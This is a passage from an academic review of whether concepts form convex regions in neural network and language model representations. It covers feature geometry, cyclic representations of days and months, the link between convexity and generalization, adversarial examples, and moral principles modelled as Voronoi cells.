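Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the polytopes and right angles would appear anyway. They got much the same plots when they repeated the analysis with five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and again with an untrained output layer. As noted in the discussion of convex hulls, a random point in a high-dimensional space almost never falls inside a polytope with few corners. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to each other. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.02, and whitening brings the word vectors even closer to perpendicular.

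In an invented hierarchy from Golechha and colleagues, the step from a category to its subcategory is perpendicular to the category's vector, whatever the words mean. Suppose six words a to f have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and let a alone be a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3 and "lant" is a. The dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself, so the step from "blegg" to "lant" is exactly perpendicular to "blegg".

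In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and described several new ones. Replacing the parent concept with a random one removes the right angle, so high dimension alone doesn't explain it. Shuffled words keep the right angle for the same reason as the bleggs: the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Park and colleagues therefore estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 for real words and fell to about −0.2 for shuffled ones. Likewise, if we estimate "blegg" from b and c only, its dot product with "lant" is 0 but its dot product with itself is 1/2, so the right angle is lost. Real words keep it because a mammal missing from the sample of animals still resembles the animals in the sample.

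The reply supports part of the claim about hierarchy, but it does not restore the polytopes as evidence. Park presents the polytopes as a natural consequence of representing concepts as vectors with a length. In theory, the words of each subcategory gather at a corner, but Park reports that they are slightly dispersed in practice.

The hierarchical pattern may also have a simple cause. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear together in text. In their example of organisms, the measure of co-occurrence falls by about 71% with each step along the tree. They prove that the main directions of variation in word vectors learned from such statistics first separate plants from animals, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in Gemma-2B's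 output layer and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns only from which words occur near each other. A model therefore needs no special mechanism for hierarchy, and some of the flat boundaries between its categories may reflect which words people use together.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that subject areas, such as organisms and people's occupations, occupy different subspaces with a similar internal layout. On a measure of how much the shapes of two clouds of points differ, hierarchical areas were on average 1.88 from each other and 4.87 from non-hierarchical or random data. The subspaces only loosely resemble Gärdenfors's domains, because they correspond to subject areas rather than sets of integral dimensions.

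### Intersections of half-spaces

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds concepts from attributes, which show what makes something a bird in a way that a polytope of subcategories doesn't. Each attribute, such as "has feathers" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold, which together define a half-space. A concept is the overlap of its attributes' half-spaces. Overlaps of convex regions are convex, so every concept built this way is convex if its attributes have flat boundaries. Adding an attribute shrinks the region, so "eagle" lies inside "bird".

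These concepts form a lattice, so any two have a most general common subconcept (their meet) and a most specific common superconcept (their join). The meet combines the attributes of both, so it is convex. In the formal definition, the join keeps only the attributes that both concepts share, so it is also an overlap of half-spaces and therefore convex. Xiong's geometric description instead makes the join the union of the two regions, which need not be convex. Under the formal definition, if dogs have fur and live with people, while wolves have fur and live in packs, their join is everything with fur, including cats. This fits Gärdenfors's view well, because the natural concept that covers two others is usually a broader one rather than "dog or wolf".

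Xiong tested the account on five WordNet domains in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The largest domains had more than 7,000 objects each. Xiong used GPT-4o, another language model, to choose the attributes and label which objects had them. For each attribute, Xiong estimated a direction and a threshold and used them to predict which objects had it. The F1 score, which penalizes both false positives and missed cases, was 78% to 83% for animals, plants and foods and 70% to 75% for events and cognition. Random predictions scored 45% to 50%, and a baseline that used averages scored 50% to 68%.

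Xiong also predicted which concepts are kinds of others by comparing their attribute scores. The F1 scores ranged from 57% to 77% and were higher than those of the averages in 14 of 15 comparisons, all except plants in Mistral-7B.

These results show that many attributes have roughly flat boundaries, but not that whole concepts are convex regions, because errors accumulate when half-spaces are combined. If each of five attributes correctly included 80% of a concept's members and the errors were independent, only 33% (0.8⁵) of the members would be inside all five half-spaces. Xiong avoids this problem by replacing strict membership with graded scores. Also, none of the methods compared fits a curved boundary, so the errors could come from GPT-4o's labels, from noise or from attributes whose regions are not half-spaces.

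### Sums of mixtures in a vision model

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose bounded regions rather than half-spaces, which extend without limit, for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. The model cuts each image into patches and computes an activation vector for each patch. Under their Minkowski representation hypothesis, this vector is a sum of several weighted averages, each taken over a few vectors called archetypes. For example, one average might give the most weight to rabbit among animals, another to brown among colours, and a third to fluffy among textures.

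Suppose the archetypes for animals are rabbit at (0, 0) and horse at (4, 0), and those for colours are brown at (0, 0) and white at (0, 3). A patch that is three quarters rabbit and one quarter horse gets (1, 0) from the animals. If it is also two thirds brown and one third white, it gets (0, 1) from the colours, and the sum puts it at (1, 1). All possible sums fill a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 units high, which is convex, and the patches that are more rabbit than horse fill its left half, which is also convex.

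The account assumes convexity, and Fel and colleagues explicitly connect it to Gärdenfors. They also derive it from how attention heads average vectors and add up the results. But as described earlier, this averaging happens within one image, while the convexity of a concept is about the points between different instances.

Their evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of vectors and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Trained on 1.4 million images, it had 32,000 dictionary vectors, used 8 for each patch, and captured more than 88% of the variation. Many dictionary vectors were more alike than they should be if features were nearly independent directions, in which case the vectors should be close to perpendicular. The activation vectors for a single image's patches also formed a connected cloud with few dimensions,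 even after the researchers removed position information.

These findings count against the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, but they fit other shapes as well as sums of mixtures. A curved sheet, for example, would also be connected and have few dimensions. Any bounded set of points in DINOv2's 768 dimensions fits inside a polytope with 769 corners, so calling every patch a mixture of archetypes is informative only if a few archetypes are enough.

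Another of their findings fits better with concepts as directions than as bounded regions. To classify images, the model relies partly on "elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere in an image except on the object in question. The region outside a half-space is convex, unlike the region outside a bounded one.

### Days and months on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a single line. Engels and colleagues define a feature as irreducible if no rotation of the space splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can be split into independent parts, and breeds of dog into parts that are never active together. A circle can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other.

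Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping similar dictionary vectors from sparse autoencoders and examining what each group represented. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The researchers changed activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use these circles to calculate with days and months, such as working out which day is two days after Monday. Xiong acknowledges that cyclic concepts like these may not fit the lattice account.

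Circles are a problem for convexity because the average of different points on a circle lies inside it, not on it. If the months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0), July is at (−1, 0). Their average is (0, 0), the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months and represents none of them. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly on the same circle, no two are exactly opposite, but Monday and Thursday are nearly so, at 154° apart. Their average is only 0.22 from the centre and equally close to Tuesday and Wednesday. The average of all seven days is the centre.

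Like the circle of saturated hues, the ring of days is therefore not convex along straight lines. But if a model assigns each point to the day with the nearest angle, Monday is a convex wedge of about 51° and the weekend is a convex wedge of about 103°. The working days fill the other 257°, and a wedge wider than 180° is not convex. The average of Monday and Friday, for example, falls in the weekend wedge.

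Yet a linear probe could make both the weekend and the working days convex. On an axis from the centre to the middle of the weekend, Saturday and Sunday are at 0.90, Monday and Friday at 0.22, and the other days below 0, so a straight line at 0.56 separates the two groups. The activation vectors are the same in both cases, so whether "working day" is convex depends on how the model treats the points between those vectors.

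The centre of the circle may also have a meaning. In Park and colleagues' account, it lies inside the polytope for the category and could represent an unspecified day of the week. Circles are therefore clearer evidence against the claim that every concept is a single direction than against convexity.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle of days is a continuous scale, the points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this when phrases about early or late times shifted the representation towards the neighbouring day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea in three language models and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states. Its main results come from Llama-3.1-8B.

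Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activation vectors of the seven days and moved the model's activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near a day and changed rapidly between days. They then measured how strongly tiny changes at layer 2 affect layer 28. Earlier studies had found that this sensitivity is low around activations that real inputs produce. Here it was lowest at the seven days and along lines running outwards from them, like the spokes of a wheel. The effect weakened but did not disappear when they removed the words for days from the model's possible outputs, so the choice between seven words doesn't fully explain it.

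The gaps between days on the ring hardly encoded the time of day. In sentences giving a time and a day, clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the model's predicted hour, whereas an equally large change off the ring shifted it by one to two hours. When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, the representation moved mainly along the spokes rather than between them, which would fit a centre that represents no particular day.

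Finally, they collected 49,678 excerpts from web text that ended in the name of a day. The activations gathered around the seven spokes and left the gaps between them empty. Different contexts shifted all seven days together without rotating them. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that most geometric accounts treat concepts as static objects. The arrangement of the days seems stable, although its position depends on the context.

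The abrupt changes between days that Gupta and colleagues found are what one would expect if each day had its own region, with a boundary about halfway to each neighbour. Such regions would be close to a Voronoi tessellation with the days as prototypes, but they did not measure convexity. Their results also matter for replacing straight lines with paths along a fitted curve, because such a path can follow the shape of the data and still pass through points that no real input produces.

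This may not hold for other curved representations. Gupta and colleagues cite work that found helices for numbers and map-like layouts for places and dates. On a helix, convexity again depends on the choice of dimensions. One coordinate grows steadily, so "more than 50" can be a half-space. If the helix makes one turn every ten numbers, "ends in 7" is a narrow, convex wedge when viewed along the axis, although the same numbers are scattered along the number line.

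Nava and Wyart also cite a finding about word vectors learned from co-occurrence. Gradual attributes, such as the season of a month, produce circles and other smooth shapes, while discrete attributes, such as gender, produce parallel directions. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". So the shape of a concept may reflect patterns in text more than how a model reasons. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle in its calculations.

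### Recovering human quality dimensions

None of these spaces has axes that people would recognize as sweetness or brightness. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) try to recover such dimensions from language models. They turn a food's name and a description of a prototype, such as "a very sweet food", into vectors and use their dot product as the food's sweetness.

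This barely worked in unmodified models, because descriptions and names occupied different parts of the space. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the models to align the two. They used 123 properties with examples, such as "long river" with the Nile and the Amazon, and in some versions also human ratings from other domains. They tested the method on human ratings of 590 foods, which they kept out of the training data. Llama3-8B ordered pairs of foods correctly 53.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 72.6% afterwards, with chance at 50%. It did best on saltiness (79.1%) and worst on bitterness (60.6%).

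Training on the 123 properties alone gave 72.4%, although few of them concern perception. The model therefore probably already contained most of the information about taste, and fine-tuning made it accessible. Dorszewski and colleagues' maps had a similar effect in image models.

The method supports the idea of quality dimensions, but it doesn't test the convexity criterion. If "sweet" is defined by a threshold on a dot product, it is automatically convex, as it would be for any direction. A test of convexity would place foods in the recovered six-dimensional taste space and check whether categories such as "dessert" have gaps. The method provides rankings rather than distances, but rankings are enough to determine whether one food lies between two others under the city-block metric, because this depends only on the order of the foods on each dimension. However, errors in the rankings would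 create false gaps, and at 72.6% accuracy there would be many.

Colour would be a better domain for such a test because researchers already know the human colour space. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which language models had trouble predicting the colours of objects, partly because people write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana". Kumar and colleagues report that recent models do better. Gupta and colleagues cite another 2021 study, which found that models' representations of colours reflect the geometry of human colour perception. These results don't show whether the colours that a model calls "blue" form a convex region, or whether its colour vocabulary is efficient.

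To find out, researchers could have a model name the 330 chips of the World Color Survey and apply the tests used for human languages, including the comparison with rotated vocabularies. They would also have to measure convexity in the model's activations, because a model that has learned English colour words from text could reproduce English speakers' convex categories without representing them as convex regions.

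## Whether convexity predicts generalization

Gärdenfors expects convex concepts to be easier to learn. If so, after fine-tuning, a neural network should better recognize the classes that were already convex beforehand. Tětková and colleagues tested this on their five types of data. For each class, they compared the convexity score in the pretrained network with recall after fine-tuning (the share of the class's examples that the network recognizes). The correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, each with a margin of error of 0.06.

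The study compares classes within a network rather than different networks, so the correlation gives no direct reason to prefer the more convex of two pretrained networks. Jensen nevertheless extends the result to models, saying that the more convex their regions are, the better they learn a specialist task.

### The strength of the relation

In the journal supplement, Tětková and colleagues report a correlation of 0.265 between graph score and recall for the 1,000 classes of photographs. This correlation is weak, though with so many classes it is too large to be due to chance. If both quantities follow bell curves, the more convex of two randomly chosen classes will have the higher recall about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the two quantities were unrelated. The three estimates of intrinsic dimension had weaker correlations with recall, between 0.015 and 0.083.

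For each type of data, the supplement also gives R², the share of the variation in recall that a straight line through the data accounts for. The last column of the table shows the average R² for n classes if convexity and recall were unrelated, which is 1/(n − 1).

| Data | Classes | R² | Average R² without any relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.072 | 0.001 |
| Wrist-sensor recordings | 4 | 0.690 | 0.333 |
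| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 0.121 | 0.053 |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 0.008 | 0.111 |
| Blood cells | 8 | 0.183 | 0.143 |
| All types together | About 90, including 50 of photographs | 0.268 | 0.01 |

The highest figure, 0.690, comes from only four classes, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would reach it about 17% of the time. Among the individual data types, the relation is clearly stronger than chance only for photographs, where convexity accounts for 7% of the variation.

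For spoken digits, there was hardly any variation in recall for convexity to predict. The fine-tuned network made about 7 mistakes in 6,000 recordings. Even if they had all been on the same digit, recall for that digit would still have been almost 99%.

The pooled figure of 0.268 is hard to interpret because, as Tětková and colleagues warn, scores for different types of data are not comparable, since they depend on the number of classes and the amount of data. Suppose one data type has four classes with convexity scores of 10%, 10%, 30% and 30% and recalls of 70%, 80%, 70% and 80%. Another has scores of 70%, 70%, 90% and 90% and recalls of 90%, 100%, 90% and 100%. Within each type, R² is 0. For all eight classes it is 0.72, only because the second type has higher values of both. Pooling can also hide a real relation if the type with the higher scores has the lower recalls. To avoid both problems,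 researchers could subtract each type's average score and recall before pooling.

### Convex classes and easy classes

Some classes may be both convex and well recognized because they are easy. Zebras look much like each other and unlike most other animals, so any good image network will probably put them close together and recognize them. Convexity would then result from the class being easy and would not help the network learn it.

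A convexity score is useful for predicting how well a class will be recognized after fine-tuning only if it improves on a prediction from the class's recall under a linear probe on the pretrained network. If the probe recognizes 90% of the zebras and 30% of the screwdrivers, one would expect the fine-tuned network to recognize a larger share of the zebras too. Tětková and colleagues trained such probes but did not test whether convexity improves on predictions from their recall.

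It could remove the whole effect. Suppose that the probe's recall has a correlation of 0.6 with recall after fine-tuning and 0.4 with convexity. These two numbers are invented, but neither would be surprising. The correlation between convexity and final recall that remains after taking the probe into account is then

(0.265 − 0.6 · 0.4) ÷ √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.4²)) ≈ 0.03.

The comparison matters even more because the probe also supplies the labels for the convexity measurement, and it mislabeled more than half of the photographs. If it confuses screwdrivers with pens and knives, the region it labels "screwdriver" contains a mixture of objects. That may well lower the graph score, which would then partly measure the probe's accuracy.

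Convexity could add the most to predictions of generalization where fine-tuning changes accuracy a lot. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 37 percentage points for photographs and 36 for spoken digits, but only by 9 for newsgroup posts, 8 for blood cells and 5 for wrist-sensor recordings.

Tětková and colleagues also connect their result to few-shot learning, in which a model learns each class from a few examples. Their networks were trained on far more examples than that. The speech network, for instance, was fine-tuned on about 24,000 recordings of ten digits. A direct test would give the network one or five examples of each class and check whether it learns the convex classes faster.

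### Between known examples and beyond them

Convexity helps a network classify new inputs that lie between its training examples, but not inputs that lie beyond them or come from a different source, such as drawings when all the examples were photographs. If the points 2 and 5 on a line belong to a convex class, so does 3. But 6 may or may not belong to it, because the intervals from 2 to 5 and from 2 to 100 are both convex.

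*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides points outside the convex hull of the examples into two kinds. Reaching points in the smallest flat space that contains the examples is extrapolation, and reaching points outside that space is hyperpolation. Interpolation covers points inside the hull. With examples at (0, 0) and (2, 0), the point (1, 0) requires interpolation, (3, 0) requires extrapolation and (1, 1) requires hyperpolation.

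Whether convexity predicts generalization depends heavily on the choice of space, as a well-known failure shows. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network on even numbers to output the number it received. The network worked for other even numbers nearby but produced nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 3 lies between 2 and 4, but if the network receives numbers in binary, every even number ends in 0, and the final 1 of an odd number puts it outside the flat space that contains the examples.

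A network can place inputs from a different source anywhere in its representation space. For example, it may put drawings of dogs far from photographs of dogs, even if the photographs form a convex region.

Even between known examples of a class, a convex decision region guarantees only that the network gives the same answer, which may be wrong. If a photograph of a wolf produces an activation vector between those of two photographs classified as dogs, a network with a convex dog region will also classify the wolf as a dog. Convexity can prevent such mistakes only if the photographs that actually show dogs also form a convex class in that space.

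### How often new data lie between old data

In a space with many dimensions, a new input almost never lies between the old ones. One reason is that almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19% of a disc's area, but more than 99.99% of a 100-dimensional ball's volume. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that data with many intrinsic dimensions require extrapolation even if the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones.

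Balestriero and colleagues conclude more broadly that the success of image networks can't depend on how they behave inside the hull of the training images, because the networks perform very well even though practically every new image is outside it. This greatly weakens the argument from convexity. Convexity guarantees that a class contains the hull of its known members, but that guarantee almost never applies if new members almost never fall inside the hull.

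They also show that two-dimensional plots can be misleading. They plotted all the corners of a high-dimensional cube with eight common methods, including t-SNE. No corner of the cube lies in the convex hull of the others, but in the plots many appeared to lie between others. Plots of a network's classes can therefore make new examples seem to fall between old ones when they don't.

An image can be outside the hull without being far from it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was outside the hull of the training images in pixel space. The distance averaged 10% of the hull's diameter and was at most 27%, so the network has to extend its decision boundaries only a little way beyond the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classifying images requires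 significant extrapolation even in a learned space with 64 dimensions.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objects that the hull should be measured in a space with fewer dimensions. He studied small networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images and have 128 neurons in their last hidden layer. He trained a second network to compress each activation vector into a few numbers and reconstruct it. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in this compressed space nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images.

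That last result is due in large part to the low number of dimensions. When Balestriero and colleagues randomly projected raw pixels onto ten dimensions, between 81% and 89% of the test images were also inside the hull. The hull also surrounds the training images of all classes together, so being inside it does not determine whether an image shows a dog or a lorry.

### Nearness and betweenness

Bonnasse-Gahot's more important finding is that being inside the hull hardly matters for whether the network classifies an image correctly. With 16 numbers instead of eight, about half of the test images were inside, so he could compare the two groups. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor. Images outside the hull but close to a training image were usually classified correctly, while those inside the hull but far from one were more often misclassified. This dependence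 on nearness was even stronger in better networks.

Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions extrapolate beyond the convex hull but come close to interpolating along the curved surface on which the data lie. He adds that networks are probably poor at extrapolating beyond that surface. This favours the graph convexity score, which follows the data, over the Euclidean one.

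But the graph score may predict recall because it measures nearness. A class will score high if its members' nearest neighbours are mostly each other. In the supplement's comparison of 24 ways to cluster photographs, the normalized graph score correlated at 0.86 with the silhouette coefficient, which compares distances within a cluster with distances to the nearest other cluster. A simpler score would be the share of each point's neighbours that belong to its class. If this predicted recall equally well, the paths between distant members would add nothing to the prediction.

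*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for some very smooth functions, stable extrapolation slows convergence less in high dimensions than in low ones. In one dimension, as the approximation becomes more detailed, the error shrinks exponentially within the range of the data but only as a power law when extrapolating stably beyond it. In infinitely many dimensions, the error follows a power law both inside and outside that range. These results concern functions whose values vary smoothly, so they don't directly apply to classes with sharp boundaries.

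### Radius and dimension

Other researchers predict performance from the size of a class and the number of directions in which it varies. They call the cloud of a class's activation vectors a class manifold. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, ask how many classes a layer can hold if a flat boundary has to divide them into two randomly chosen groups, with each class entirely on one side. The capacity is the largest number of classes per neuron for which this usually works. If the classes have many dimensions and unrelated positions, it is approximately

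capacity = (1 + 1/R²) ÷ D,

where R is the radius of a class relative to the distance between class centres, and D is its effective number of dimensions. In the image network AlexNet, D fell from over 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and R fell from over 1.4 to 0.8. With D = 80 and R = 1.4, the formula gives 19 classes per 1,000 neurons. With D = 20 and R = 0.8, it gives 128.

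Cohen and colleagues also measured an untrained network, a control that Tětková and colleagues did not include. Its capacity hardly improved from layer to layer. When they shuffled the images among classes in the trained network, capacity didn't improve at all. The improvement therefore results from training and depends on grouping the images by their real classes.

Their theory does not depend on whether a class is convex. A flat boundary with all members of a class on one side also has their convex hull on that side. A horseshoe-shaped class therefore has the same capacity as its convex hull.

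Ben Sorscher and colleagues developed a related theory of few-shot learning, which *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* explains. The learner averages m examples of each of two new classes and assigns every further image to the class with the nearer average. If the classes have the same radius and vary in directions unrelated to the line between their centres, the formula for the share of errors simplifies to

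error = H(½ · S · √(m · D)).

Here S is the squared distance between the centres divided by the squared radius, and H(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its average. With S = 0.4, D = 25 and a single example, the error is H(1), or about 16%. It falls to H(2), or about 2%, if D rises to 100 or if D stays at 25 and there are four examples.

More dimensions help here because an example usually differs from the centre of its class in some accidental way, such as lighting or pose. When there are many dimensions, the accidental differences in one image are unlikely to resemble those in another, so they rarely mislead the learner. However, more dimensions reduce capacity, because a class that varies in many directions is harder to keep on one side of a boundary.

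The few-shot theory describes each class as an ellipsoid, which is convex, and its predictions agreed well with experiments on 1,000 new kinds of object in a trained image network. Real classes are surely not exact ellipsoids, but the differences seem to have little effect on a learner that uses prototypes. The learner's performance depends on how far apart the classes are, how widely they spread and in which directions. Classes that do well on these measures probably also have high convexity scores, which could explain the correlation between convexity and recall.

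Which of these properties matters most depends on the system. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, applied the theory to brain scans and found that differences in few-shot accuracy between areas of the human visual cortex came from the distance between class centres. In most layers of neural networks, they came from the number of dimensions.

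### New classes and corrupted images

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for measurements on familiar data that predict performance on unfamiliar data. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10, all with similar accuracy, then froze each one and trained a linear probe on classes absent from the network's training data. The probes did better if the original classes had a higher effective dimension and a higher "utility", a measure that drops towards 0 as the representations of each class shrink to a point.

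They also compared two publicly available versions of each of 20 image networks. The second version was always more accurate on ImageNet, but often did worse on nine other collections of images. For example, one small network's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.9% on ImageNet but fell from 42.8% to 25.9% on types of aircraft. When dimension and utility both predicted that the same version would do better, they were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. But for the three vision transformers, dimension and utility were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. The convexity results for photographs also come from a vision transformer, so it is unclear whether the finding applies to them.

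These results suggest that more convexity is not always better. Neural collapse raises the graph score to its maximum by shrinking each class to a tight cluster, and this kind of compression went with poor transfer to new classes. The graph score can't distinguish a tight cluster from a broad region that contains no points from other classes, because both score 100%. Chou and colleagues did not measure convexity, so the conflict between convexity and transfer is still a conjecture. High dimension alone isn't enough for good generalization, since untrained networks have it and generalize poorly.

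When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same but corrupted the images, for example by adding noise or changing the brightness, ordinary test accuracy became the best predictor, though it was not always reliable. A measurement that predicts how well a network learns new classes may therefore fail to predict how well it recognizes familiar classes in images from another source.

### Adversarial examples

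Adversarial examples are a hard case for any account that relies on the shape of a class. A slight alteration to a photograph of a cat may be invisible to people but cause the network to classify it as a dog.

Even in pixel space, convex decision regions don't prevent an imperceptible change to an image from changing a classifier's answer. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "dog" if the total is above 0 and "cat" otherwise. Both decision regions are half-spaces, so both are convex. If a photograph of a cat has a total of −5, raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 increases the total by 10,000 · 0.1 · 0.01 = 10. The new total is 5, so the classifier answers "dog", although nobody could see the difference.

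In a deep network, the dog region is guaranteed to be convex only in the last hidden layer. Convexity there limits which activation vectors count as dogs, but not which images the earlier layers turn into such vectors. An altered photo of a cat can produce a vector in the middle of the dog region. Convexity then spreads the error, because every point between that vector and one from a real dog photo is also in the region. The region also extends far beyond the vectors that real photos produce.

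Gärdenfors could reply that adversarial examples reveal a fault in the space rather than in the shape of the concept. The original and altered photographs look almost identical to people, so they should be almost the same point in a conceptual space. If they are far apart in the network's last hidden layer, distances there don't represent dissimilarity as people perceive it. This reply is fair and protects the thesis about human concepts, but it also means that a class with a high convexity score in such a layer may still include things people wouldn't put in it.

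The usual measurements can't reveal the problem, because researchers calculate convexity from ordinary images and often use the network's own labels. They could add altered images to the sample and label them as people would. If the network represented an altered image of a cat among images of dogs, the image would still count as a cat, and any shortest path through it between two dog images would lower the graph convexity score.

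## Whether moral concepts are convex

Most tests of the convexity criterion concern things people can see or hear, but developers may also want a model to avoid harm, treat people fairly or respect their autonomy. Hernández-Conde's objection that abstract domains may not share the geometry of perceptual ones applies strongly to morality, because it has no agreed similarity space like the one for colour. Gärdenfors's two main books do not discuss whether moral principles could be regions in such a space.

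### Moral principles as Voronoi cells

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2017) has tried to build a moral space, naming Gärdenfors as his inspiration. He develops the method in his book *The Ethics of Technology*. Each point is a case in which someone faces a moral choice, and the distance between two cases represents how morally dissimilar they are. Each moral principle has paradigm cases, which serve as prototypes. A new case falls under the principle whose paradigm case is nearest, so the principles divide the space into Voronoi cells. Peterson bases this on Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike.

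Peterson later proposed the method for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. He considers it an advantage that developers could use the method without first writing a utility function, which assigns a number to the value of every outcome.

For *The Ethics of Technology*, Peterson asked people to compare the moral similarity of pairs of cases and to choose a principle for each case. They tended to choose the same principle for cases they considered similar, and up to 90% agreed on the principle for some paradigm cases. In a review of the book, Shrader-Frechette objects that people may have different things in mind when they judge moral similarity. If one person compares cases by how catastrophic the consequences are and another by fairness, the average of their answers doesn't describe any single concept.

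### How well the principles separate

Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, responded with a larger survey of students in an engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University. They analysed responses from 392 of the 475 students who completed it, excluding those who failed attention checks, misunderstood the instructions or admitted to too little effort. The students read ten cases of 100 to 200 words, two for each of five principles. They rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale and chose the principle that should apply to each case. In one version of the survey, the students rated similarity before seeing the principles.

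The table's last column shows the share of students who chose the intended principle, as a range across that principle's two cases and the two versions of the survey.

| Principle | An intervention is right only if it … | One of the two cases | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | includes reasonable safeguards against uncertain but real threats | Ignoring an unproven warning before the Challenger launch | 79–86% |
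| Autonomy | does not reduce people's independence, self-governance or freedom | Internet censorship in China | 69–83% |
| Sustainability | does not significantly deplete resources in the long term | Biofuel for transport | 73–76% |
| Fairness | does not lead to unfair inequalities | Subsidies for broadband in North Dakota | 59–66% |
| Cost-benefit | has a greater net benefit than every alternative | Requiring the most cost-effective car safety features first | 46–68% |

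The intended principle was the most common choice for every case, but only 9% of the students chose it for all ten. Their similarity ratings also varied widely. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.29 in one version and 0.23 in the other, but the averages over all students were very stable, with a reliability of 0.99.

Stable averages don't fully answer Shrader-Frechette, because they could combine the answers of groups who use different criteria. A second analysis is more helpful because it allowed each student to give the dimensions of a shared space different weights. No student's weights were close to zero, so the students seem to have had some criteria in common, although they disagreed about how much each one mattered.

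Verheyen and Peterson used multidimensional scaling to turn the average ratings into maps. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle were close together and the five pairs were distinct. In two dimensions, autonomy and fairness were indistinguishable. The three-dimensional maps had a misfit of 0.088, only just below the limit of 0.092 that Verheyen and Peterson derived from random data. The maps also passed a test against shuffled versions of the students' ratings, by a much wider margin.

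Most of this structure comes from the similarity within each pair. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case per principle, most of the 32 possible maps failed the test against shuffled ratings. The full maps also reproduced small differences between cases better than large ones. This is a serious weakness for studying convexity, which depends on what lies between cases that are far apart.

### Why the survey doesn't test convexity

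Verheyen and Peterson use one prototype per principle and Euclidean distance, which makes every Voronoi cell convex, as shown earlier. Their construction therefore doesn't test whether the principles form convex regions, and can't confirm the criterion.

With two prototypes per principle, a region is the union of two cells and need not be convex. Suppose the fairness prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and an autonomy prototype is at (2, 1). The point halfway between the fairness prototypes, (2, 0), is 2 units from each of them but 1 unit from the autonomy prototype, so it is in the autonomy region. This is less likely in the students' maps, where the two cases for each principle are close together.

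Ten cases are also too few to reveal a violation of convexity. With only two per principle, the ten cases would almost certainly have passed the earlier tests with convex hulls and flat boundaries even if Verheyen and Peterson had paired them at random. A proper test would need many more cases, including some that people place between a principle's two paradigm cases.

Even a successful test would concern a different concept from the one developers care about. A case is in the fairness region if it should be decided by applying the fairness principle, whatever the decision is. One of the two fairness cases is about whether it would be right to subsidize broadband for rural Americans who lack it. The other is about whether SpaceX may leave the residents near its launchpad without compensation. Someone could call the subsidy fair and the lack of compensation unfair, yet both cases are in the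 same region. Peterson's cells group moral questions by topic, so a model that has learned them would still have to learn which acts are fair.

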